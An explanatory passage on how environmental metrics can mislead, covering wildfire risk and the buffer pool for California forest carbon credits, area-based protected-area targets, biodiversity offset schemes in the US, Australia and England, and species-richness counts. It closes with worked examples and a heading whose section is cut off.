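Some of the credited carbon in a dry forest is also fuel for wildfires. After more than a century of firefighting, California's forests have far more trees per acre than they once did, most of them small. Thinning the trees or burning the undergrowth under controlled conditions makes a later wildfire less severe, but it immediately lowers the carbon stock, and owners of credited forests face a penalty if they reduce that stock significantly.

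*Carbon costs of different pathways for reducing fire hazard* explains that whether such treatment saves carbon overall depends on how likely a wildfire is and how much the treatment reduces the damage. Suppose thinning removes 10 tonnes of carbon per acre and reduces the loss in a wildfire from 60 tonnes to 20. Thinning then saves 40 tonnes if there is a fire, so it saves carbon overall only if the chance of fire while it remains effective is above 25 percent. An owner who doesn't thin keeps the 10 tonnes and leaves much of the extra risk to the pool.

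*Managing nature-based solutions in fire-prone ecosystems* (Herbert, Haya and colleagues, 2022) compared 31 credited projects in California with land in the same regions where the state had funded fuel reduction. The credited forests had more fuel in 2016, and over the next four years fuel loads fell on the state-funded land but not, on average, in the credited forests. Vegetation became less green on both kinds of land between 2015 and 2021. That is normal where crews have removed plants, but in the credited forests it suggests a higher fire risk.

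CARB offers a small reward for reducing fuel. An owner who completes an approved treatment can deposit up to 2 percentage points less of a project's credits, so a project that earns 1 million credits can sell up to 20,000 more. Most owners in California do not use this option.

The comparison does not prove that credits discourage owners from reducing fuel, because owners who receive a fuel-reduction grant have already decided to do the work and were bound to do more of it. A better test would compare credited forests with similar ones that had neither credits nor grants. Still, the owners of credited forests have promised to store carbon for a century, and there is little sign that they were protecting it from fire.

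### Is the pool still solvent?

The pool has not run out. CARB reported a balance of 28.3 million credits in 2025 (Badgley, 2025, *California's forest offset program has a reporting problem*). Any credit in the pool can cover any kind of loss, so burned forests remain insured even after the credits set aside for fire are used up. The Climate Trust has argued that new projects in places with fewer fires, such as coastal Alaska, could replenish the pool.

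CARB can therefore cover losses today, but it has promised to do so for a century. Badgley estimated that fires had used almost 40 percent of the pool in roughly a decade. At that pace, the rest would last about 15 years without new deposits. New projects would add deposits, but the pool would also have to insure their forests.

Using other shares to cover fire losses works only if those shares are larger than needed, and Badgley and colleagues found no evidence of that. CARB's ratings do not list drought, although hotter droughts now kill trees on a scale that few scientists expected when CARB designed the programme. The largest share covers financial and management risks, for which projects deposit at most 9 percent. An analysis of credit ratings suggests that even the safest companies have about a 20 percent chance of defaulting within 100 years. But a bankrupt owner's forest might survive,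 so the default rate overstates the likely carbon loss.

A rough comparison with the estimate by Wu and colleagues suggests that the pool's 28.3 million credits would cover only about a third of the 82.4 million that the 116 projects need. At the low end of the estimated range, the projects would need about 29 million, roughly the whole pool, which would leave nothing for bankruptcies or other projects.

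The reported balance can also be years out of date. The Lionshead Fire burned a project in Oregon in 2020, but five years later neither the owner nor CARB had published the loss. Badgley estimated that counting the loss would shrink the pool by about 10 percent. CARB and the project's registry had told CarbonPlan that the owner reported the loss properly, and that the information was not public for technical reasons.

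### How much carbon is left after a fire?

The number of credits that CARB cancels depends on an estimate of the carbon left in the burned forest. When CARB issues credits, its rules require "conservative" methods, meaning ones more likely to understate the climate benefit than overstate it. In April 2026 CARB proposed a different meaning for reversals, under which methods for measuring a damaged forest "must err on the side of overestimating actual onsite carbon stocks", so that uncertainty would not lead to extra withdrawals from the pool.

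Suppose a forest held 100 tonnes per acre before a fire, and a survey finds 60 left, give or take 10. The best estimate of the loss is 40 tonnes. If the assessors instead report 70 tonnes left, CARB cancels only 30 credits. The pool looks healthier, but 10 tonnes have probably entered the air without credits being cancelled to cover them. Over many fires, such errors would tend to cancel out, unless the estimates were all biased in the same direction.

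The California Forest Carbon Coalition, an advocacy group for forest offset projects, made this objection in *15-Day Modifications to Proposed Amendments to the Cap-and-Invest Regulation* (2026), a letter to CARB. It called the missing tonnes "unrecognized atmospheric harm". It accepted the aim of preventing withdrawals based on weak estimates and did not ask CARB to drop the definition before the vote, but it wanted CARB to treat the question as unresolved and take it up in later workshops. CARB's *Notice of Public Availability of Modified Text* (2026) describes the change as clarifying what "conservative" means in different contexts.

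CARB's board adopted the amendments in May 2026, and they took effect on 1 September. CARB's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* (2026) lists no later changes except minor corrections unrelated to this definition. The definition is therefore probably in force, although CARB corrected and revised its final order before the effective date.

The amendments also extend the deadline for verifying a loss from 23 to 30 months. CARB's *Summary of Comments and Agency Response* says this gives owners enough time in complex cases, and that the amendments do not change any specific accounting procedures. But a longer deadline could also make the reported balance lag further behind actual losses.

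### Rimba Raya

Verra, a registry that issues credits for projects around the world, has a buffer pool of over 70 million tonnes, according to *Embracing imperfection*. Rimba Raya, a project in southern Borneo that aims to protect peat forest from palm plantations, contributed credits to the pool. It has earned 33.6 million credits, and no palm plantations have replaced the forest.

Fires came instead. They entered the project in mid-August 2026, as a strong El Niño was developing, and burned a little over 25 percent of its area, according to Badgley (2026), in *Rimba Raya, the fifth largest offset project in the world, has burned*. To estimate the loss, Badgley used the project's own report on smaller fires there in 2010 and 2011, which had cost 47.1 credits per hectare:

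47,237 hectares × 0.25 × 47.1 credits per hectare ≈ 556,000 credits

This assumes that the new fires were about as severe as the old ones. If they burned deeper into the peat, the loss would be larger.

The estimated loss is less than 2 percent of the credits the project has earned, and the project's deposit of 3.8 million buffer credits is almost seven times the loss. But Verra had already put the whole deposit "on hold", so those credits were not available. Badgley does not know why, but suggests that the hold may be related to the project's legal troubles. Verra's pool is large enough to cover the loss with credits from other projects, but at the end of November it was unclear which credits Verra would use.

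## Do protected-area targets protect the places under threat?

Like Rimba Raya, national parks and marine reserves prevent losses only where farming, logging, fishing or mining would otherwise have caused them. But the main international target for such areas is a percentage of land and sea, which a government can reach without protecting any place under threat.

### The targets and the official count

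In 2010 governments adopted the Aichi Biodiversity Targets under a UN treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity. Target 11 was to protect 17 percent of land and 10 percent of the sea by 2020. Its successor, Target 3 of the Kunming-Montreal framework, aims to conserve 30 percent of each by 2030 and is often called "30x30".

Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas* gives the official count for August 2026, first for protected areas alone and then with "other effective area-based conservation measures" (OECMs) included. OECMs are a newer category, covering places whose management benefits wildlife, whether or not that is its main purpose.

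| | Target for 2020 | Target for 2030 | Protected areas | Protected areas and OECMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and inland waters | 17% | 30% | 17.36% | 18.45% |
| Sea | 10% | 30% | 9.81% | 10.03% |

The protected share of the world's oceans passed 10 percent in April 2026, six years after the 2020 deadline for reaching that target, according to Watchmen Daily Journal's *Over 10% of world's oceans now under protection* (2026). Without other effective area-based conservation measures (OECMs), coverage was still below 10 percent in August.

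Both targets also set conditions on quality. Under Target 3, governments must manage the areas effectively and form them into "ecologically representative, well-connected and equitably governed systems". A representative system includes a share of every kind of ecosystem, and a connected one lets animals and plants move between its parts.

Progress on these conditions is slower and harder to measure. Protected Planet (2024) reported that 17.6 percent of land was in protected areas or OECMs, but only 8.52 percent was both protected and connected. About a third of the sites that conservationists class as most important for biodiversity had no protection. According to Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026), fewer than 7 percent of protected and conserved areas have a reported assessment of how well they are managed, and only 14 percent of threatened species have enough habitat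 under protection.

Barnes, Glew and colleagues (2018), in *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy*, explain why governments pursue the percentage anyway. The percentage is simple, cheap to measure and easy to compare between countries, while "effectively managed" is none of these. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, in which the measurable part of Target 11 became the whole target in practice. They compare this to judging a health service by its number of hospital beds, without checking whether it has trained staff or its patients survive.

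### The cheapest way to reach a percentage

Suppose a government has to protect another 1,000 hectares to meet its target. Remote mountain land costs $50 per hectare, because nobody can make much money from it. Land at the edge of a spreading farm district costs $1,000 per hectare. The government can spend $50,000 in the mountains or $1 million near the farms, and both choices add the same amount to the percentage of the country's land that is protected.

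Placing protected areas where there is little pressure to use the land or sea is cheap, and conservationists call it residual protection. Forest owners with no plans to log have a similar cost advantage in California's carbon market.

A better measure of success is conservation impact. Pressey, Visconti and Ferraro (2015), in *Making parks make a difference*, define it as the difference between the outcome in a protected area and the counterfactual. If the 1,000 hectares of mountain land face no threat, protecting them avoids no loss. Suppose instead that the government protects just 100 hectares near the farms, where 5 percent of the remaining forest disappears each year. If protection stops the clearing completely, the loss avoided in ten years is

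100 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 40 hectares

The mountain reserve adds ten times as much to the percentage of area protected. Even with only $50,000, the government could buy 50 hectares near the farms and avoid about 20 hectares of loss.

### Mountains, drylands and empty seas

In *High and Far*, Joppa and Pfaff (2009) divided 147 countries into one-kilometre squares. For each country, they tested whether features such as slope and distance from roads predicted which squares were protected. The table counts only countries where a feature made a statistically significant difference.

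| Protection is more likely on land that is | Countries where this holds | Countries where the opposite holds |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper | 107 | 25 |
| Higher | 88 | 52 |
| Further from roads | 108 | 26 |
| Further from cities | 107 | 33 |
| Less suitable for farming | 76 | 56 |

The first four patterns are too strong to be due to chance, but the weaker pattern for farmland could be. The bias was also stronger for the strictest reserves, so governments tended to impose the tightest rules on land that faced the least threat.

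These data are from 2007, three years before the Aichi targets, so the 17 percent target cannot have caused the bias. Governments already preferred cheap land, and a target measured in area did nothing to discourage this, although the text of Target 11 specified representative systems.

*Bias in protected-area location and its effects on long-term aspirations* (Venter, Magrach and colleagues, 2018) compared protected areas established before 2004 with those added between 2004 and 2014 to see whether the newer ones were better placed. Neither group was concentrated in places with many threatened vertebrates, and both appeared to avoid good farmland.

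The areas added in that decade covered 85 threatened vertebrate species that had previously been unrepresented. Venter and colleagues calculated that a plan designed to cover such species could have reached 3,086 with the same area, or 2,553 for the same cost. Governments could not have followed an ideal plan exactly, and a species can decline inside a reserve, so these figures do not show how many species were lost. But the gap is so large that even a mediocre plan should have covered far more than 85 species.

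Covering more species need not cost much more, either. Venter et al. (2014), in *Targeting Global Protected Area Expansion for Imperiled Biodiversity*, estimated that if future expansion took both cost and species into account, it could adequately cover five times as many threatened vertebrates as the cheapest plan, at 1.5 times the cost.

Devillers, Pressey and colleagues (2015), in *Reinventing residual reserves in the sea*, found that ten huge reserves, including some that governments had announced but not finalized, made up more than 53 percent of the world's protected sea. For six of the ten, they could estimate the average catch between 1950 and 2000, before the reserves existed. In five of those six, it was between 0.008 and 0.020 tonnes per square kilometre a year, less than a tenth of the world average of 0.278. In the sixth, it was 0.171.

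Devillers and colleagues also examined the network of reserves that Australia announced in 2012. Over the previous 11 years, catches had been 5.6 to 13.9 times lower in the places chosen for reserves than in areas left open to fishing. Most fishing and other extraction takes place on the shallow continental shelf. Zones closed to fishing covered only 2.3 percent of the typical shelf region, compared with 16.4 percent in deeper regions. The final plan, adopted in 2018, opened still more of the network to fishing.

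### What have protected areas achieved?

The bias in location also makes protected areas look more effective than they are. Joppa and Pfaff (2010) give the example of Egmont National Park in New Zealand, a volcanic cone that contains much of the forest left in its landscape. If we simply compared the park with the lower land around it, we would attribute all the difference in forest cover to protection, although some of the forest might have survived anyway because of its elevation. More careful studies therefore compare parks with similar land outside them, as Stapp and colleagues did for California's forest projects.

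Reynaert, Souza-Rodrigues and Van Benthem review such research in *The Environmental Impacts of Protected Area Policy* and conclude that protection has usually had at most a modest effect on forest cover. The effect is stronger where there is pressure to develop the land, which fits the argument about residual protection. A 2024 study of forests between 2000 and 2022 found protection to be about 30 percent effective, according to Down To Earth's *Study shows protected areas only 30% effective in combating deforestation*.

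Li et al. (2024) looked at habitat more broadly and reported that protected areas were 33 percent more effective at reducing habitat loss than unprotected areas. The protected areas did well at keeping out buildings, but less well at preventing deforestation and the spread of farming. Larger and stricter areas generally lost less habitat. Some of that advantage may come from location, because the strictest reserves tend to be on the steepest and most remote land.

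Campaign for Nature cites a finding that 73 percent of more than 160,000 protected areas lost habitat between 2003 and 2019. Some of those areas may have prevented much larger losses, so the figure does not by itself show widespread failure.

Protecting threatened places is not enough if nobody enforces the rules. The Chaco, a dry woodland region in South America, is one of the world's deforestation hotspots. Only a third of its protected areas effectively curb woodland loss, probably because of poor funding and weak law enforcement, according to Humboldt University of Berlin (2025). Most of the effective ones also reduced losses in their surroundings, and clearing rarely moved to neighbouring land.

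Imperfect protection of threatened land can prevent more loss than a reserve that faces no threat. If protection cut the annual loss on the 100 hectares near the farms by only a third, it would avoid about 11 hectares of loss in ten years, compared with none in the mountains.

### Areas that count but protect little

A marine protected area may allow fishing across most of its extent. Some Australian reserves permitted trawling and oil and gas development when Devillers and colleagues studied them, but their entire area still counted towards the total area protected.

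Official coverage of the world's oceans was 8.4 percent in 2024, according to Protected Planet's report that year, but only 2.8 percent of the ocean was in reserves that allow little or no extraction. Counting less strict reserves as well, protection had been put into practice in 5.7 percent. In 2026 the UN Environment Programme warned that destructive activities may be taking place even in actively managed reserves, according to Down To Earth's *Nearly 10% of global ocean now protected, 2% increase since 2024*.

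Expanding protected areas can also spread a limited budget more thinly, which Barnes and colleagues call resource dilution. Eco-Business' *Nature funding falls for second year* reports that funding for protected and conserved areas fell from more than $1.2 billion in 2023 to $1 billion in 2025. Official coverage grew over roughly the same period. These figures give reason to doubt that management kept pace with area, though they don't show that any particular park got worse.

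OECMs raise a different problem, because registering one can increase the national percentage without changing how the land is managed. A city might keep a forest intact to protect its drinking water, and the forest could qualify if wildlife also benefits. The official definition is demanding on paper, requiring "positive and sustained long-term outcomes" for biodiversity, but a forest the city has looked after for a century might already meet it. Registration might still help later if a developer wants the land.

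So far, OECMs have added little to total coverage. In August 2026, 7,432 OECMs added 1.09 percentage points on land, and 230 added 0.22 points at sea, enough to bring marine coverage above 10 percent. OECMs would matter much more if governments relied on them for a large part of the remaining increase to 30 percent.

### Should governments drop the percentage?

Barnes and colleagues argue that conservationists should stop treating greater coverage as progress and set targets for results, such as an end to deforestation inside protected areas. They also object that pressure on a government may vanish once it has met a percentage target. By 2024, 51 countries and territories had already protected more than 30 percent of their land.

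In *The mismeasure of conservation*, Pressey, Visconti and colleagues (2021) examined the targets being negotiated for what became the Kunming-Montreal framework. They found that nearly all used measures that are poor indicators of impact and could divert money from achieving it. They proposed that governments predict where protection would prevent the most loss and set targets accordingly.

Supporters of the percentage target reply that it gets governments to act. In *COP17* (2026), a statement at the end of that year's UN biodiversity conference, Campaign for Nature director Brian O'Donnell pointed to the growing number of national biodiversity plans as a sign of ambition. Barnes and colleagues themselves call the number "a powerful motivator". Countries added about five million square kilometres of protected area at sea in two years, according to Watchmen Daily Journal. It is uncertain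 how much of this growth the target caused and how much loss the new reserves will prevent.

Another reply is that remote places may not stay safe. Suppose that in year 20 a road reaches the 1,000 hectares in the mountains, and farmers begin to clear 5 percent of the remaining forest each year. By year 30, effective protection would have prevented the loss of about 400 hectares. The same $50,000 spent on 50 hectares near the farms would have prevented the loss of only about 39. Buying cheap land early could therefore be the better investment if the road is likely. If the chance of a road is only one in ten, the two purchases would be expected to prevent about the same loss.

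In *Residual marine protected areas five years on*, Devillers and colleagues partly accept this argument. They favour a mix of reserves, some to stop current threats and others to guard against later ones. But they point out that not every remote place will come under threat, and that species near cities and ports may decline while governments protect distant waters. Anyone defending a remote reserve should therefore be able to say what threat they expect and roughly when.

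Impact is also harder to measure than area, because wildlife may take years to respond to protection and some threats arise far outside a park. Pressey, Visconti and Ferraro give the example of African elephants, whose survival depends partly on reducing the demand for ivory. Pressey and colleagues nevertheless argued in 2021 that predicting impact is feasible.

Even good predictions could become unreliable once governments are judged by them. An impact target needs a baseline, which a government could exaggerate just as a carbon project can. Independent forecasts would reduce this risk, as would deciding in advance which unprotected places to use for comparison.

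A less drastic option is to keep the percentage but apply it to smaller, more specific areas. When Australian planners rezoned the Great Barrier Reef in 2004, they aimed to close a minimum share of each of its 70 ecological regions to fishing. Devillers and colleagues call the result exemplary because the planners could not meet their objectives using only the least-used waters. However, the planners moved some zones after the first draft to limit the effect on fishing. Within some regions, the closed zones may also be in places where nobody could have trawled.

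## Does "no net loss" prevent loss?

A "no net loss" rule lets a developer destroy habitat if someone creates, restores or protects enough habitat elsewhere to balance the loss. This compensating habitat is called a biodiversity offset. Under most of these rules, developers must first avoid and reduce damage, and use offsets only for what remains. Bull and Strange (2018), in *The global extent of biodiversity offset implementation under no net loss policies*, counted 12,983 offset projects in 37 countries.

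### How an offset ledger works

To decide how much habitat is "enough", regulators need a unit for counting losses and gains. England requires many new developments to deliver a "biodiversity net gain" of 10 percent. Rampling, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving biodiversity net gain by addressing governance gaps underpinning ecological compensation policies*, describe how the English metric converts each patch of habitat into biodiversity units:

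units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Each habitat type has a preset distinctiveness score, such as 2 for "modified grassland", a low-value type, and 4 for "other neutral grassland", which is more natural. Condition is an ecologist's judgement of the state of the patch. Strategic significance depends on whether local plans identify the location as important for nature.

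Multipliers also reduce the score of habitat that a developer promises to create, to account for delay and the risk of failure. Lowland calcareous grassland is hard to create, so its risk multiplier is 0.33, and a developer has to promise about three times as much of it as if it were easy to create.

Suppose a developer builds on 10 hectares of modified grassland in moderate condition. If condition runs from 1 (poor) to 3 (good) and location makes no difference, the loss is

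10 × 2 × 2 = 40 units

With the required 10 percent gain, the developer needs 44 units. The developer promises to create 5 hectares of other neutral grassland in good condition, on bare land that currently scores nothing. If the multipliers for delay and risk come to 0.75, the promise is worth

5 × 4 × 3 × 0.75 = 45 units

The ledger shows a gain of 12.5 percent, although the new grassland covers 5 hectares, half the area of the old one. The actual result depends on how the new grassland turns out.

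| Condition of the new grassland | Units in the ledger | Units on the ground | Compared with the 40 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 45 | 60 | +20 |
| Moderate | 45 | 40 | 0 |
| Poor | 45 | 20 | −20 |
| Nobody creates it | 45 | 0 | −40 |

The multiplier provides some margin for error, since a moderate result still matches the loss. It would also make up for failed projects on average if the failure rate were predictable. But no multiplier helps if developers routinely skip the work. A multiplier also doesn't give wildlife anywhere to live while the new habitat matures, which the English metric assumes can take up to 32 years.

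Errors in scoring the original site matter just as much. If the 10 hectares were really other neutral grassland, the true loss was 80 units, and even a replacement that went exactly to plan would fall 20 units short.

Such errors are easy to make. In *Exploring the ecological outcomes of mandatory biodiversity net gain* (2021), zu Ermgassen, Marsh and colleagues gave seven grassland specialists the survey data for 13 patches from developers' assessments. The specialists agreed with the assessments on both habitat type and condition only 31 percent of the time, and they were not unanimous on the type of any patch. The sample is small, and honest mistakes could raise or lower a score. But developers pay the consultants who score the sites, and they save money when the original site scores low.

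### Credit for protecting what already exists

Many schemes also give credit for protecting existing habitat. The amount of credit for this "averted loss" depends on how fast the scheme assumes the habitat would otherwise have declined, as with carbon credits for avoided deforestation.

*Locking in loss* (Maron, Bull and colleagues, 2015) examined these assumptions in offset policies across Australia. Every jurisdiction allowed averted-loss credits, but few stated their baseline, so Maron and colleagues inferred it from how each policy calculated credits. The steepest baseline implied that vegetation was losing 4.2 percent of its extent or condition every year. On average, the baselines were more than five times steeper than recent rates of vegetation loss. A rapid decline in condition could have justified them, but the policies that separated condition from extent did not assume one.

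Suppose a district has 200 hectares of woodland, and a scheme assumes that all of it is shrinking by 4.2 percent a year. After 20 years, 85 hectares would be left (200 × 0.958²⁰). A developer clears 115 hectares now and permanently protects the other 85. Under that assumption, the clearing removes 49 hectares that would have survived the 20 years, and the protection saves 49 that would have disappeared. The scheme therefore records no net loss, although the district has lost more than half of its woodland.

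If the real rate of decline was 0.84 percent, a fifth of the assumed rate, then 169 hectares would have survived without the deal. The deal has left the district with 84 hectares fewer than that. In the words of Pannell Discussions' *Environmental offsets 5* (2025), "whatever is assumed will become the reality". Even if the 4.2 percent was accurate, the deal has only made the assumed decline happen sooner.

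South Australia requires offsets to deliver benefits 10 percent greater than the damage. In this example, such a rule would leave about 89 hectares of woodland instead of 85, which does little to correct for a baseline that assumes steep decline.

"No net loss" can therefore refer to two goals. The absolute goal is to have at least as much habitat as today. The relative goal is to have at least as much as there would have been without the development and its offset. The woodland deal meets the relative goal but misses the absolute one by 115 hectares. Maron, Juffe-Bignoli and colleagues (2021) warn in *Setting robust biodiversity goals* that loosely worded net goals can lead to perverse outcomes.

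The goals can also differ in scope. A government may promise no net loss for the whole country but require offsets only from builders and mining companies. Habitat can then keep shrinking because of farming or illegal clearing, even if every regulated project fully makes up for its damage.

### Wetlands in the United States

The United States has one of the oldest no-net-loss policies, having adopted no net loss of wetlands as a national goal around 1990. Under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, developers need a permit to fill many wetlands, and regulators can require them to create or restore other wetlands in return.

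Regulators mostly measured progress in acres. *Compensating for Wetland Losses Under the Clean Water Act*, a 2001 review by the National Research Council, a government adviser, concluded that the programme was not meeting the goal of no net loss for wetland functions, such as filtering water and providing habitat. The country seemed to be gaining wetlands because permits had required about 1.8 acres of compensation for every acre filled. However, developers never built some of the promised wetlands, and others did not meet the conditions in their permits.

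Even restored wetlands may not fully recover. *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems* (Moreno-Mateos, Power and colleagues, 2012) compared data from 621 restored or created wetlands with data from natural ones. Up to a century later, measures of plant and animal life were on average 26 percent lower than in natural wetlands, and measures of functions such as storing carbon in soil were 23 percent lower. As a rough guide, 1.8 acres at three-quarters of natural quality would be worth more than the acre lost. So if developers had built everything they promised, the ratio might have been high enough to make up for the loss, but only after a long delay.

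Developers can buy credits from mitigation banks instead of building wetlands themselves. In Florida, the banks are private projects that restore degraded land, often former pasture, to wetland in the same region, according to the American Economic Association's *Environmental market design* (2026). Banks can restore habitat before a developer destroys any, which reduces the delay and the risk. American banks also earn credits for improvement over the land's current state rather than over an assumed decline. Rampling and colleagues cite research showing that this approach has delivered additional wetland.

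But these banks can move wetlands away from places where people need them. A wetland just upstream of a town absorbs water that would otherwise flood houses. Developers want to build near towns, where land is valuable, while banks can restore remote land more cheaply. An acre-for-acre trade may therefore preserve wetland area and still increase flooding.

*Conservation Priorities and Environmental Offsets* (Aronoff and Rafey, 2023) estimates the private gains and flood damage from wetland offsets in Florida. Compared with conserving wetlands directly, offsets produced gains of $2.4 billion for buyers and sellers between 1995 and 2020. Taxing developers based on the flood risk at each location would have prevented $1.6 billion of new flood damage while reducing those gains by less than $0.8 billion, or one-third.

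The problem extends beyond Florida. *Spatial Selection Undermines Flood Protection in U.S. Wetland Markets* covers 915 markets across the contiguous United States and estimates that the wetlands lost to development provided on average about 4.1 times as much downstream flood protection as the wetlands that replaced them. The ratio was as high as 78 in some cases. According to the preprint, the markets may still have maintained total wetland acreage.

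### How often do offsets succeed?

The broadest evidence comes from zu Ermgassen, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies*. They searched 15,715 articles for studies that observed outcomes under such policies and found only 32, from five countries. These studies covered 48 policies or individual offsets. Seventeen achieved no net loss, 15 did not, and 8 had mixed results depending on what the researchers measured. For the other 8, the studies reported only whether developers met regulatory standards.

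The results varied with the type of habitat and offset. The groups in this table overlap.

| Group | How many achieved no net loss |
|---|---|
| Wetland projects and studies with a clear measure | Half |
| Studies of forest habitats or species | 0 of 4 |
| Studies of averted-loss offsets | 0 of 6 |
| Created or restored sites larger than the damaged site | 7 of 11 |
| Created or restored sites no larger than the damaged site | 2 of 12 |

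The forest result is worrying because about two-thirds of the world's offsets are in forests. But all the forest studies came from Australia, and most involved averted-loss credits, so the problem may lie with the credits rather than with forests. In one New South Wales programme, landholders cleared 21,928 hectares of native vegetation, and the offsets protected 83,459 hectares, nearly four times as much. The programme still did not achieve no net loss, because vegetation was declining more slowly than expected. The protected land would take many decades to make up for the clearing.

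The reported successes may be overstated. Seven of the 12 evaluations of whole programmes reported no net loss, but all seven measured only habitat area. Where researchers measured habitat quality, it tended to be lower at the offset than at the site the offset replaced.

Part of the advantage of larger offsets comes from how the review scored them. When a study reported a density, such as fish per square metre, the review multiplied it by the offset's relative size, so an offset with half the density of fish but twice the area would count as a full replacement. That is reasonable if the aim is to maintain the total number of fish, but it doesn't show that larger offsets are in better condition.

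Many developers also failed to do what their permits required. Studies defined compliance differently, but none reported a rate above 75 percent, and the lowest was 4 percent. Even full compliance would not guarantee success. American permits, for example, often require a new wetland to meet set standards, such as a limit on invasive plants, rather than to match the wetland it replaces.

### England's biodiversity net gain

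England made a 10 percent biodiversity net gain mandatory for major developments in February 2024 and for small ones that April. *How England got to mandatory biodiversity net gain* describes the policy as the widest-reaching of its kind in the world when it began. Developers usually have to maintain the gains for at least 30 years, according to *Changes to biodiversity net gain exemptions*, a summary by the law firm Anthony Collins.

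The policy avoids the main fault of the Australian schemes because it measures gains against the present state of the land rather than an assumed decline. It also requires gains to exceed losses by 10 percent, though Rampling and colleagues point out that this surplus is the most that can count as an improvement for nature, since the rest only makes up for damage.

Six councils introduced similar requirements early. The 2021 study by zu Ermgassen and colleagues examined plans for 48 developments in these councils' areas, covering about 1,000 hectares. Developers promised 20.5 percent more biodiversity units but planned to reduce the area of green space by 34 percent. As in the grassland example, they planned to replace low-scoring habitat with a smaller area of better habitat.

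That could be a good trade, since much of the lost land was farmland. But wildlife would benefit only if the better habitat appeared. Of the promised units, 95 percent were on or next to the building sites, on land that the developers owned or managed. Some were patches of grass and scrub among new houses, where people, pets and traffic may disturb wildlife.

These promises are also hard to enforce. Councils had little money for routine monitoring, and few residents would notice or report that a meadow had reached only moderate condition. Even if someone reported it, official guidance told councils to act only in cases of "serious harm to a local public amenity". A developer who has sold the houses therefore has little financial reason to spend much on the meadow.

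Using 18 more months of data, Rampling and colleagues estimated that 27 percent of all units were at high risk of non-compliance. This is much lower than the 95 percent on developers' land because it counts only on-site habitats that needed to reach a better condition and were unlikely to be checked by councils. They also found a simple calculation error in 21 percent of applications. Councils had approved half of those applications, which suggests that many lacked the staff or expertise to check the figures. In the two years before launch, the government gave each local authority either £26,807 or £43,467 a year to prepare, according to Designing Buildings' *Risks to the long-term effectiveness of the biodiversity net gain scheme*.

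One remedy is to move more of the gains to dedicated sites elsewhere, which landowners must list on a public register. But demand has been low. In its market review *Biodiversity net gain two years on*, the property firm Savills counted 197 registered sites, with around 28,000 units available and about 1,500 sold.

The rules changed several times in 2026. According to the environment department's post *Biodiversity Net Gain* (Defra, 2026), developments of up to 0.2 hectares have been exempt since 6 August unless they harm a habitat on the national priority list. Developers of other minor sites can now go straight to off-site units, which could ease the enforcement problem. The government also ended the exemption for people building their own homes. According to Defra's guidance *Biodiversity net gain* (2026), the government extended the 10 percent requirement in November to major infrastructure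 projects such as power stations and motorways.

The exemption for small sites removes roughly half of all development sites from the scheme, according to *Small sites, big losses* (2026), an analysis of 505 developers' plans by the campaign group Bristol Tree Forum. These sites cover much less than half of the land, and Defra argues that the change lets councils concentrate on larger developments, which do the most damage. But losses on exempt sites are no longer recorded. The limit applies to the area marked on the planning application, so developers also have a new reason to keep that area small.

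In its October budget, the government announced another exemption, for housing on previously developed land of up to 1.5 hectares. The RSPB's *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026) objects that some of this land is rich in wildlife. A former oil refinery at Canvey Wick, for example, is home to 3,200 species. The RSPB also says that about 86 percent of planning applications claimed an exemption in the scheme's first year, more than half of them on the grounds that they affected hardly any habitat. Many of these claims may have been valid, but the charity says developers widely abuse this exemption because they can declare the value of small sites themselves.

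It is too early to know whether the promised habitats are appearing. Natural England's *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) Evaluation Report* (2026) found that the system's processes were working and that developers were considering ecology earlier. But few developments under the mandatory rules were complete, so the evaluators could conclude little about the effect on wildlife.

### Are flawed offsets better than none?

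Most of the evidence so far tests whether offsets fully replaced what developers destroyed. Defenders of offsets can reasonably reply that much of this development would have gone ahead anyway, so offsetting should be compared with leaving the damage uncompensated.

In the grassland example, a developer who creates only a poor meadow still provides 20 units to set against the 40 lost. Without the rule, the developer might have provided none, so an offset that misses its target by half can still reduce the net loss.

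This defence works only if the council would have approved the development anyway. If it allowed the houses only because a meadow was promised, the offset led to a loss of 20 units. The ledger is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which one occurred.

Requiring offsets can also discourage damage by making it expensive. Suppose biodiversity units cost £25,000 each. Building on the 40-unit field would require 44 units, at a cost of £1.1 million. A field of the same size in poor condition would need only 22 units, so choosing it would save £550,000. But the developer could save just as much by persuading a consultant to score the better field as poor, so the cost deters damage only if someone checks the scores.

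Studies of completed offsets may understate the benefits of these rules because damage that a charge has prevented is hard to observe. In Oregon's Willamette Valley, wetland area did not decline overall after the federal government adopted its no net loss goal. The researchers suggested that regulation may have discouraged people from converting wetlands at all. In their 2019 review, zu Ermgassen and colleagues caution that other conservation policies could also have contributed. Total wetland area fell in Florida and in 20 North Carolina counties under the same federal policy, though the policy may not have covered some of those losses.

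The case is weakest for averted-loss credits on land that faces no threat, because the developer's payment then saves nothing.

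## Can species counts and indices track the state of nature?

England's biodiversity units measure the places where wildlife might live. Counting the wildlife itself seems more direct, and the simplest count is species richness. It is easy to understand and fairly cheap to record, but it treats rare and common species equally.

An island might have 20 species of native land birds, 5 of which live nowhere else. If ships bring rats that wipe out those 5 species, and 8 species that are common around the world, such as house sparrows, become established, the island will have 23 species. That is 3 more than before, but the world has 5 fewer. The island's count is accurate, but it would mislead an official trying to prevent extinctions.

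### Islands with more species than before

Many real islands have changed in a similar way. In a 2002 paper, Dov Sax, Steven Gaines and James Brown compared extinctions and new arrivals on oceanic islands. Among land birds, arrivals roughly balanced extinctions, so the number of species barely changed. The number of plant species roughly doubled, because arrivals far outnumbered extinctions. UCSB's *Increasing Biodiversity Is Not Always Best* warns that such changes may undermine the functioning of local ecosystems.

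New Zealand now has 2,069 introduced plant species growing wild, more than it has native ones. Yet The New York Times (2008) reported only three documented extinctions of native plants.

Some ecologists object to treating introduced species as worthless or simply harmful. An introduced bird might spread the seeds of native trees whose original dispersers have died out, and scoring the bird as zero would miss that benefit. But the benefit does not make up for the extinction of another species. Reporting arrivals and losses separately, as with gross gains and losses in forest area, avoids offsetting one against the other.

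There seems to be no well-documented case of a conservation programme rewarding invasive species through a richness count, so this remains mainly a known weakness of the measure. It could become a practical problem if a funder paid per species, because establishing common species costs much less than saving rare ones.

### Stable counts, changing species

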